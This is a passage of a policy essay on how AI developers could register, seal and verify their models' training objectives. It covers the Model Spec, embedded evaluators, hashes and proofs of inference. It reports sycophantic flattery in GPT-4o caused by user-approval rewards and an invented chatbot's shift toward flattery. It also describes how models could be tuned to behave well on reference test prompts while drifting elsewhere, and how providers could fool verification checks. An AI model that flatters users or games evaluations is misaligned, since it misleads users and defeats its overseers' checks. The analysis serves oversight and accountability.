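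The revision of the Model Spec that OpenAI announced on 29 October 2026 shows how much a reader can learn from a public version history. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also updated the chain of command, which determines what a model should do when instructions conflict. OpenAI added a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want, and retired much of its detailed guidance on style. Readers can compare the change in style guidance with OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which describes an earlier edition with a section called "Use appropriate style".

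A public history of changes can reassure readers as well as alarm them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new editions in detail, using a document that showed the differences. He found that OpenAI had moved or reworded many passages, often piecemeal, but judged the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Someone who read only about the five new values might have expected a much bigger change.

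But the history of a specification covers only what OpenAI says it wants from its models. If the company had a reward signal that favoured the style in the retired guidance, the published editions would be the same whether it removed that signal on 29 October, removed it weeks earlier, or kept it. They would also be the same if OpenAI had started that day to choose between candidate models by how many subscriptions each one sold. The date is also a poor guide to how the models behaved for users, because the models still lagged behind the new text.

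Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that a developer under public pressure might change a model's specification without changing the model. He proposes that system cards include a test for every behaviour in the specification, or explain why there is none. He notes that the card for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex discusses actions that destroy data but does not clearly include a test of whether the model pauses for approval when it should. Under his proposal, developers would also keep reporting after release and collect significant violations in one place, which would help outsiders distinguish an isolated failure from a pattern.

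Chan's proposal might have made a difference to GPT-4o. If it had applied to updates, OpenAI would have had to test for the sycophancy that its Model Spec discouraged, or say publicly that it had not. Chan also wants developers to describe their internal processes, including any protection against unauthorised changes to the system prompt. He notes that xAI's August 2025 risk framework included no such protection, although xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for Grok's behaviour that May.

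Chan's reports would make departures from a specification visible to people who cannot run many tests themselves. They depend on the developer's own measurements and on specifications definite enough to measure, though developers under pressure to show good results might write vaguer ones. They also depend on the specification containing the objective. Chan recognises this limit and expects that a published specification would be unlikely to disclose something objectionable, such as a model's secret loyalty to a particular person or group.

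### Who could respond

Ball had argued for disclosure in 2024 with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, just after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill on which the two disagreed. *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024) calls for developers to publish their models' training goals, whether by law, voluntary commitment or industry standard. Ball and Kokotajlo give three reasons. Users could tell intended from unintended behaviour, and researchers could collect and study the unintended cases. People would find problems sooner, as they tend to when programmers publish their code. Most importantly, the two consider it a basic democratic right that people "deserve to know" the aims that developers train AI systems to pursue, especially as the systems become more capable and public and economic life depends more on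 them.

The appeal to rights is the hardest part of the case to dismiss, because a citizen could be entitled to know what a government chatbot is trained to do even if its developer never departs from the published goals. Kokotajlo and Ball assume that documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec contain those goals. But if people are entitled to know what a model is trained towards, the entitlement seems to cover a reward for users' approval as well as the specification. Kokotajlo and Ball might hesitate to go that far, because in their proposal on new capabilities they ask companies to disclose what a model can do but not the proprietary details of how they achieved it.

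In *A post-training approach to AI regulation with Model Specs*, published on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who also worked on Reward Reports, considers how publishing specifications would affect liability. He quotes Sam Altman's hope that the Model Spec would make clear "when something is a bug vs. a decision", and applies this distinction to misuse. If people often cause harm by exploiting behaviour that a developer intended, the developer could reasonably bear more liability than if people had found a way around its intentions. Lambert would begin with transparency and audits, and leave financial damages for later. He also thinks publishing specifications would reveal few trade secrets, since companies would not have to discuss their training data.

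Ball's draft would have the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforce the duty to publish. A violation would count as an unfair or deceptive practice, and the agency could seek penalties or a court order. But the duties are only to publish the specification and keep it up to date. No clause expressly makes it a violation to serve a model that departs from its specification, although duties already in force might cover some such cases. The draft would also limit how states could respond. For three years, they could not impose new obligations on how developers build and release models in four areas, including disclosure and mental health.

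McKernon and colleagues would rely mainly on customers. Businesses would have to check that the powerful models they use are registered, which would give developers a commercial reason to register them. Chan expects some customers to also ask for evidence of adherence. A government department that needs a neutral chatbot, for example, might buy only from a developer that can show that its chatbot is neutral. He thinks this could lead developers to compete, much as Anthropic's publication of a safety framework probably encouraged others to write their own.

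All of these proposals assume that someone with enough influence to act on the entries will read them. The quick reaction to Claude Fable 5's system card partly supports this, but it concerned an unusually provocative restriction, and a modest change to a reward signal in the fourth update of the year might attract no readers.

### One entry for an invented chatbot

An entry that combines the strongest parts of these proposals can be fairly short. The example below covers seven months of changes to an invented chatbot called Tern. Its developer uses two reward signals, one for how well an answer fits the specification and one for how much users are likely to approve of it.

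| In service from | Specification version | Reward signals | Launch metric | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 1.0 | Fit with specification 80%, users' approval 20% | Accuracy on a fixed set of questions | First entry |
| 11 May | 1.0 (no change) | Fit with specification 50%, users' approval 50% | No change | Users found the answers curt |
| 20 July | 1.0 (no change) | No change | Next-day return rate, among candidates at least as accurate as the May version | Accuracy no longer separates the candidates |
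| 7 September | 1.1, with a new rule against flattery | Fit with specification 80%, users' approval 20% | Accuracy on a fixed set of questions | Complaints about flattery |

Someone who followed only Tern's specification would have seen no change between March and September, although the developer changed Tern's objective in May and again in July. The May change could have had serious effects. In the earlier example of a poor business plan, moving from the March weights to the May weights changes the higher-scoring reply from the candid one to the flattering one. The developer had an understandable reason for each change and reported each one, so they count as declared changes.

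Different people could use the entries. In May, a researcher who saw that approval now carried half the weight would know to test for flattery, and could compare the new snapshot with the March one if the developer still offered both. A company that used Tern to review business plans could ask to stay on the March version. If the developer advertised Tern in August as a chatbot chosen purely for accuracy, a court could compare the advertisement with the July entry.

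Readers can learn little from the percentages unless they know how widely each score varies. Suppose the answers Tern considers all score between 0.80 and 0.85 for fit with the specification but between 0.2 and 0.9 for approval. At the March weights, fit can change the total by at most 0.04 and approval by as much as 0.14. Approval would decide most comparisons even though it officially counts for a fifth of the score. This is why the Reward Reports template includes a question about scaling, and a real register would need a similar one.

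The entry would also need more fields to cover every place where a developer can change an objective. Without them, it would have missed the changes xAI's staff made to Grok's system prompt, and it would miss any change to a routing rule.

A similar entry for GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 would have listed the new signal from users' ratings and, if OpenAI had filled in the field honestly, shown that it used return rates to choose HH. Readers might not have objected on the first day, but when the flattery began that weekend, they would have had an obvious place to look for the cause.

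Tern's developer could also have made the May change and left it out of the register. Outsiders would then have seen only that the chatbot had become more flattering, which might have been a side effect. Registration would still have made hiding the change more serious, because an entry that gives 80 per cent when the true figure is 50 is a dated, false statement. An employee reporting the change could show that the entry and the training settings disagreed, without proving that the change harmed anyone. Kokotajlo and Ball propose legal protection for whistleblowers alongside the disclosure of training goals, and the HH case suggests that the two belong together. If no employee came forward, outsiders would need some way to check the entry against the system.

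## The case for verifying the running system

Someone who reads Tern's register cannot tell a false entry from a true one. People who would put verification first consider this the main weakness of registration. A filing contains only the developer's claims, and a company can keep excellent documents about a model it no longer serves. Those who favor verification would rather work on tying documents to the served model, so that outsiders can check which system produced an answer, when that system changed and, as far as possible, how the developer trained it.

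### What outsiders can check now

Abraham and Bucknall measured how far companies allow this today. Their Silent Updates Scorecard covers nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also covers seven hosts, which run models from several developers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. The scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version labels, changelogs, the retirement of old models and the link between safety tests and released versions. Four more questions apply only to hosts.

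One author scored every company, using public documents and the ordinary API, the interface customers' software uses to send requests to a model. Each score is supported by a source, a date and a verbatim passage, and there are more than 270 rows of evidence. The other author then checked whether each passage justified its score and whether similar evidence received similar scores. Where all nine companies scored zero on a question, both authors searched for counterexamples. These checks make gross errors unlikely, but nobody else scored the companies independently, so a gap of a point or two between companies means little.

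The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8, although Meta restricted access to its API during part of the study. The pattern of the answers matters more than the totals.

| What an outsider can find | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| A version or date in the model's identifier | 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
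| A documented way to stay on one snapshot | 5 |
| Terms of service that leave outsiders free to benchmark | 3 |
| A list of which snapshot each general label currently points to | 2 |
| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to match a response to the evaluation of the model that produced it | 0 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 illustrates the zero in the last row. Its system card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". API customers can choose a dated snapshot such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card does not specify which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest to linking its results to a released snapshot. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company tested the final released snapshot, but some of the card's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal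 versions. Even when a response is labelled with the right snapshot, the customer has to trust the provider that the label is accurate.

Chatbot users can check even less. Seven of the companies run a chatbot as well as an API, and none discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses. Most of the known incidents, including the flattery in ChatGPT and the political replies from Grok, were discovered in chatbots.

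Abraham and Bucknall write that four of the nine companies document changes in the behaviour of particular versions, but the score printed next to that sentence is three. The difference does not affect their main finding. A more important limit, for anyone interested in objectives, is that none of the 29 questions covers what a company trained a model to achieve or why it released the model, so a company could earn full marks without disclosing either.

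Terms of service may also restrict outsiders who want to run their own tests. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against competing uses, which could plausibly cover it. Abraham and Bucknall count all six as restrictive, which is a strict reading, since a university researcher who publishes test results is not building a rival product. But they note that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under such a clause, and that press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. They recommend a *safe harbour*, a legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, audits or public policy. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider.

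### Three triggers for disclosure

Laws and codes often require companies to report "material" or "substantial" changes without defining them. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead, each with its own duty:

- A *capability trigger* applies when a model's benchmark scores or its refusals on a fixed set of safety questions shift beyond a threshold, or when it gains a dangerous ability it lacked before. The company must then evaluate the model again in full.
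- A *drift trigger* applies when the model's answers to a large set of prompts move further than normal variation would explain. The company must update its documentation.
- A *component trigger* applies when the company changes a part of the system around the model, such as the system prompt, a filter, the routing policy or the computing budget for each answer. The company must log the change within a fixed period.

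Of the three triggers, the component trigger is the most useful for objective switches because it does not depend on anyone noticing a difference in behaviour. It would have covered every known change to Grok's system prompt. It would also cover routing rules, which outsiders cannot observe.

But reward signals and launch metrics are not on the list of components. OpenAI would have had to report the GPT-4o update of April 2025 only if the flattery had set off the drift or capability trigger, which would have required a set of prompts that brought it out. OpenAI's own launch tests contained no such prompts. Companies might also train their models to behave consistently on the reference prompts and let them drift elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but accept that this would only reduce the problem.

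### Tying a document to the model that answers

The simplest way to identify a version reliably is a *content hash*, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the string. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each deployed model this way and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who records the hash can request exactly the same version months later. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other company, and argue that Replicate's practice shows that the obstacle elsewhere is not technical.

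Anyone who holds two files can verify that they are identical by comparing their hashes. But a customer of a hosted service sees only the hash the host reports, so a dishonest host could report the old model's hash while running a new model. The hash of a weights file also would not reveal a change to a filter or router that the host stores separately.

*Hardware-signed attestation* reduces the need to trust the host. A secure part of the chip measures the software and settings loaded on the machine and signs the result with a key that the chip's manufacturer controls. Chan suggests that developers use attestation to let outsiders confirm that the system prompt in use matches the published one, though it might slow the system down. If an xAI employee changed Grok's running prompt but not the published copy, attestation would let anyone detect the mismatch, even if the company's management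 didn't know about the change.

The customer must then trust the chip manufacturer. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation is only as good as the manufacturer's keys and firmware and the chip's resistance to physical snooping. Song adds that it ties the service to particular processors. The attestation also covers only what the chip measures, so an attestation of the prompt would still match if xAI retrained Grok.

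A cryptographic proof of inference, the computation by which a finished model produces an answer, requires no trust in the host or the chip. The provider publishes a *commitment* to the model's weights, which keeps them hidden but prevents the provider from swapping them later. It then attaches to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it. *Sable* (2026) describes one such system and compares this approach with trusted hardware, repeating the computation on other parties' machines, and statistical fingerprints of the computation. Of these methods, only a cryptographic proof can convince anyone, at any later time, without access to the weights or trust in another party.

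Such proofs recently became practical for large models, though they still require a lot of computation. Anthropic and academic collaborators presented a working prototype, FlashProve, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports its performance on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Committing to the model takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) is about 19 megabytes and takes a customer about 17 seconds to check. Producing proofs takes at least 70 times as much work per processor as running the model. That rules out proving every answer from a popular chatbot, but an auditor could ask for proofs of a few hundred randomly chosen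 answers.

FlashProve also proves a different version of the model from the one companies run. The proved version calculates in whole numbers, whereas commercial systems use rounded decimals for speed. Song points out that the two versions can diverge in long texts, so even an honest provider might be unable to produce a proof. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) therefore treats the validity of a proof separately from how closely the proved model resembles the advertised one, and reports that resemblance for each registered version.

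Song's own design saves work by checking only a random sample of the ordinary computation. If a provider cheats on half of the computation, one check misses the cheating with probability 1/2, and 105 checks all miss it with probability 1/2¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times to get a set of checks that all miss would succeed with a probability of at most 1/2⁴¹, or about one in two trillion. If the provider cheats on only a tenth of the computation, each check misses nine times out of ten, so reaching the same confidence takes 691 checks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cuts the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds in exchange for a weaker guarantee, which it describes as suitable for audits that repeat many queries and penalise providers who are caught.

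Song's commitment covers the hidden system prompt as well as the weights, so a provider could not replace the prompt without updating the commitment. Outsiders would see that an update had occurred, but not what it contained. At the default setting, a provider could substitute just under half of the words in every answer and still pass. That tolerance may be acceptable for catching a company that switches to a cheaper model to save money, but it is much less reassuring if the concern is one inserted sentence recommending the paid plan.

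### Evidence of how a developer trained the model

Proofs of inference don't show where the weights came from. To link the weights to their training, a developer could publish a hash of the training data, code and settings before training starts, then save the weights at intervals. An auditor could later repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and check whether each leads from one saved set of weights to the next, within rounding error. If they all do, the auditor has good evidence that the developer used the data, code and settings it had committed to, at least in those stretches.

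Statistical evidence requires less cooperation. A model usually assigns higher probability to text from its training data than to similar text it wasn't trained on. If a developer denied training on a collection of conversations, an auditor with access to the model's word probabilities could compare those conversations with similar ones written after the training ended. A high probability for one passage would prove little, because the training data may have included something close to it elsewhere, but a consistent difference across thousands of passages would be hard to explain unless the model had been trained on the collection.

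How much either method reveals about an objective depends on what the evidence covers. When Tern's developer moved from an 80/20 weighting to 50/50, it could have used the same data. A hash of the data alone would then have stayed the same, but a hash that also covered the settings would have changed. An auditor allowed to open the settings could have read the new weighting.

None of these mechanisms shows by itself which objective the developer intended. Suppose OpenAI had applied all of them to GPT-4o in April 2025. Users could have confirmed that HH was answering them with an unaltered prompt, and an auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI had trained it on users' ratings. But using those ratings would still have been compatible with a sincere wish for more helpful answers, which is how OpenAI later explained it. The mechanisms also would not have revealed why OpenAI chose HH over the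 other candidates, because people made that choice after the training had ended. Someone would have had to read the internal records or talk to the staff to learn the reason.

### Inspection from inside

An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator who works within a company and can use some of its internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before release is not enough, because some problems arise much earlier in development and others depend on the company's procedures. The same is true of objectives, because a developer sets them through reward settings and launch meetings, and no test of the finished model can recover these.

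In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators continuing access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models (pledge reproduced in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because information about training is commercially sensitive, but that evaluators could see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The six METR staff reportedly received company equipment and desks (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI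 Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

METR has already shown what this kind of access can add. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company added that the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded that figure. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. An assessor could check a register of objectives in the same way, by comparing the public entry for a model's reward signals with the settings the company used.

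The public still has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. Readers can therefore learn that important evidence exists but can't judge it. Gyges, writing a month before METR's team arrived, also objected that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic to act as an auditor, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they hardly make its comparison of the two reports less informative.

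OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. One of its two reports will cover training incentives, and it will see selected training data, saved versions of models and records of changes made during training.
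- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using samples of saved models, their outputs and monitoring records.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

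The access is also temporary. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), while Transluce has six weeks. ChatGPT could receive several updates after both teams leave.

All of the published terms give OpenAI some control over what the public learns. It can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Apollo's agreement does not allow redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the pilot's full report, but the public version cannot include results about models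 that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction could matter for launch metrics, because to show that a company had passed over a more honest candidate in favour of a more popular one, an assessor would need to discuss a model that the company never released.

These assessments partly cover reward signals. Apollo can hardly judge whether training encouraged models to undermine human control without looking at what the training rewarded, and METR may come across the same information in the run it is studying. But both are looking for models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, so an assessor could reasonably omit a reward for users' approval that works as the company wishes.

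Launch metrics appear to fall outside the scope. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, but companies compare return rates when they test candidate models on the public. METR's broader access at Anthropic might let it find such a metric, but because its task there is to assess risk, it would report the metric only if it considered it a risk. Extending the scope would be simple in principle. Assessors would need permission to read the reward settings and the record of each launch decision, and to state publicly whether these match what the company has announced.

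### What employees could reveal

Staff who attend launch meetings know things that no file contains. In the HH case, a settings file might have shown the new reward signal, but probably not the role of the return rate, the internal warning or the reasons for overriding it. Employees can also tell an assessor which records to ask for, which helps when a company has thousands of training runs.

OpenAI's current terms make such conversations difficult. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who has not been pre-approved contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive discussion. An employee wanting to report a false register entry confidentially would therefore have to go elsewhere. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the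 four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but a spoken account of why a candidate won might never reach the public if no document supports it.

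Chan suggests that developers state whether and when employees can blow the whistle on egregious violations of a specification. This would help when a model plainly breaks its published rules. An employee who knows that the company based a launch decision on the return rate is in a weaker position, because the specification may not mention launch metrics and the company may have broken no rule. Employees also cannot report a change they do not know about, and most xAI staff may not have known about the one in May 2025. Whistleblowing is therefore best at revealing decisions that many people took part in, and its timing is unpredictable.

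### Change without a baseline

All these methods face the objection that they can show a change but not a breach. An outsider may prove that Tern's weights changed on 11 May, and an assessor may find that approval now counts for half of the reward, but if the developer never stated the proportion, it has contradicted nothing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a similar point about safety, warning that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because AI companies make few structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

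People who favour verification have a partial answer. If companies must report changes, an unreported change is itself a breach. Under the component trigger, a company that replaces a system prompt without logging it has broken the rule, whatever the old and new prompts were for. Detecting the breach requires only the previous version as a baseline, which a hash or a commitment supplies. Proof of a change is also useful when no rule exists. A business that relies on Tern to review its plans can rerun its own tests on the day the snapshot changes, without waiting for its staff to notice the flattery.

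Companies have also published more material that could serve as a baseline than the objection implies. Release notes, specifications, system cards and advertisements all describe models, and much of their vagueness as evidence comes from not knowing which model each one describes. If OpenAI had tied its Model Spec to a particular snapshot, a test that found flattery in that snapshot would have shown that the model departed from the spec, but not whether the cause was a new objective or faulty training.

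The answer fails for reward weights and launch metrics, because companies publish almost nothing about either. Someone has to record them before an assessor can find the record false, but the entry need not be public from the start. Tern's developer could seal its reward settings and release criterion in a dated commitment, publish only the hash, and open the contents to an assessor after the launch. The assessor could then report publicly that the March entry gave approval 20 per cent of the weight and the May training run used 50 per cent, without publishing the other settings. Until that report, users would have no more warning than they had about HH.

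## The case against registering objectives

Sealing an entry protects a developer's secrets, but opponents of registering objectives have other complaints. They argue that good developers change objectives constantly, that filing would burden small companies most, and that disclosure rules seldom achieve their stated aims. Some doubt that anyone can write an objective down precisely enough to register it. In psychology, where many researchers now register their studies in advance, critics think the practice does little for science.

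### Objectives that ought to change

Developers revise rewards throughout training because they keep finding faults in them. OpenAI removed the reward signal behind the goblins, and it began correcting ChatGPT's flattery of April 2025 by rewriting the system prompt. Each repair changed what the company rewarded or instructed its model to do, so a registry would have to list the repair as well as the original mistake. If OpenAI had needed to file an entry first, people would have used the flattering model for longer. A company that wants to avoid the paperwork might also leave a mildly harmful reward in place until its next scheduled release.

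Trial registries deal with this difficulty by letting investigators replace an outcome if they record the new one and explain why. If a manufacturer recalls the device they planned to use for measuring breathing, nobody expects them to keep using it. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, cites a similar argument from psychology: a departure from the plan can make a study's conclusions more valid if the plan contained a mistake or something unforeseen happened. The rules forbid only undisclosed changes. A register of objectives could adopt the same rules and let urgent repairs take effect at once, provided they are recorded within, say, three days.

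California's training data law, AB 2013, already requires developers to post a summary of their data before they release a new system or a substantial update. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that retraining counts as a substantial update if it materially changes how the system works or performs. But OpenAI's summary describes broad sources of data across all its systems, so it could stay accurate through many updates. A registry entry that gave the weight of each reward signal would need revising far more often.

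Frequent changes would be a problem even if the rules allowed all of them. A developer that updates its chatbot monthly, with twenty small adjustments in each update, makes 240 adjustments a year, and the one that doubles the weight on users' approval may look no more important than the rest. A register could ask only for the differences between one served version and the next, which would leave out everything the developer tried and reversed during training. Somebody would still have to find the change that matters. People may also not declare their changes even when they are allowed to. Maziarz cites a check of 27 preregistered psychology studies, only one of which reported all its deviations.

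### Trade secrets and help for attackers

Competitors would like to know how a company designs its rewards, because the final weights reflect failed experiments that they could then avoid repeating. xAI has made this kind of argument about training data in its lawsuit against AB 2013, describing datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI later added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

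The argument has not succeeded so far. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continues, and PPC Land reports that the court considered the trade-secret claim "too abstract". California says xAI has not identified a specific secret that the law would require it to publish. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

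Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, explains that companies can more easily claim trade secret protection for a specific recipe than for a general description. A trade secret is information that gives a company an advantage because it has kept that information from its competitors. A developer could disclose that it filters its training data, for example, without revealing a new method of filtering. By the same reasoning, the makers of the invented chatbot Tern could hardly claim that rewarding users' approval is a secret, but they might well claim that the 50 per cent weighting is. A public register that left out such figures would be easier to defend in court, but it would have missed Tern's change in May, which altered only the percentages.

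The risk from attackers depends on which part of the objective a developer publishes. If an entry described how a grader recognises dangerous requests, people could word their requests to avoid detection. If it gave the exact weight of users' ratings, a group promoting a product might work out how many coordinated ratings it needed to influence the model. A launch metric, such as the return rates OpenAI looked at for ChatGPT, is much less useful to an attacker.

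The usual reply is to let developers withhold the sensitive parts, as SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, does. According to a summary by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), developers may redact public disclosures only as much as they need to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) warns that developers may still be able to avoid accountability by invoking trade secrets. Filing the full text confidentially with a regulator would reduce this risk, because someone outside the company could check whether the redactions were justified. In a later article, Hattingh accepts that disclosure to regulators alone could plausibly meet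 some of the public's interest.

### How a developer could seal an entry

A developer that doesn't trust a regulator with its reward settings could publish a hash of them instead, the same kind of string that Replicate uses to identify models. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer writes a file that lists the version, its reward signals and their weights, and the launch metric. It adds a long random number.
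2. It runs the file through a hash function. A common one, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters.
3. It sends the string to the register, which publishes it with the date. The developer keeps the file.
4. When an auditor or a court later asks for the file, the developer hands it over. The auditor runs the same function and checks that the result matches the published string.

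The random number stops rivals from guessing the file's contents. Without it, a rival that knew everything in the file except one whole-number percentage could hash all 101 possible versions and see which one matched. The string also commits the developer to one file, because preparing two different files with the same SHA-256 string would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts by the best publicly known methods, far more than any computer could make.

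A match proves only that the developer, or whoever gave it the string, had exactly this file by the published date, not that the file is true or that training used it. Tern's developer could seal a file that says 80/20, train at 50/50, and pass the auditor's check. It could also seal several files with different weights and later open whichever suited it, unless the register accepted only one string for each release.

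Someone would therefore need separate evidence to link the sealed file to the training, such as an auditor's reruns of parts of the training. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists proofs of such a link among the open research problems for training data. The paper also points out that two passages with the same meaning but slightly different wording produce unrelated hashes. That matters less for reward settings, which a developer stores in one exact form. But correcting a typo would change the hash as much as doubling a weight would, so the public would learn only that something in the file had changed.

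Researchers already use private entries on AsPredicted, a website for registering studies. The site lets entries stay private indefinitely because it expects that requiring publication would deter some researchers from registering. The blog post *The paper is the preregistration of the replication* disputes this and argues that publicity should make registration more appealing. AsPredicted's reason applies to voluntary schemes, and a law that required AI developers to register would not need to attract them.

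### The cost to small developers

Perault makes the argument about costs in *AI Model Facts*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Disclosure laws punish inaccurate or incomplete statements, so companies have to spend heavily to avoid errors. A large platform may employ thousands of lawyers, while a startup may have none. Startups could also face different filings in different states, and money spent on compliance could not go toward their products. Perault expects the market to become more concentrated as a result, and therefore argues that lawmakers should impose a mandate only if its benefits "clearly outweigh the cost to Little Tech", the firm's term for startups.

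Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, so it has a financial interest in light rules for them. Perault also gives no estimate of what a filing would cost. The basic reasoning is still plausible, because a fixed legal cost takes a larger share of a small company's budget.

Lawmakers can answer much of this objection by exempting small companies. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act targets small developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), although some of SB 53's duties have no financial threshold. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that the companies SB 53 covers "are basically already doing these things" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025)). AB 2013, by contrast, has no size threshold. With an exemption, however, a small company that trained a companion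 chatbot to discourage users from saying goodbye might never have to register that aim.

Perault's alternative to current proposals also includes a duty to update. Developers of base models, on which other companies build, would publish a short fact sheet with each release, giving details such as the release date, supported languages and benchmark results. They would have to revise it whenever they knew that a material component had changed. The fact sheet has no field for objectives, but if a startup can afford to maintain it, it should also be able to afford adding a line that names the launch metric.

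Perault also argues that many disclosure mandates violate the First Amendment, which limits the US government's power to compel speech. Courts most readily accept commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. In one of Perault's examples, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a law requiring social media companies to report on their moderation policies because the law made them express a view. On this reasoning, a company would find it harder to object to disclosing a percentage from its settings file than to explaining how it ranks human values. Under trade-secret law, it could more easily object to disclosing the percentage, which is the more valuable secret. A public register would therefore need entries that are factual enough to comply with the First Amendment but general enough to protect trade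 secrets.

It is unclear which disclosures the courts will let states require. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. The xAI case is before the same court, and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief supporting relaxed review for laws that inform people about commercial products.

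### Three ways disclosure can fail

Even a lawful and affordable register might achieve little. Shen and Liu's team identify three gaps between the aims of data transparency laws and their results.

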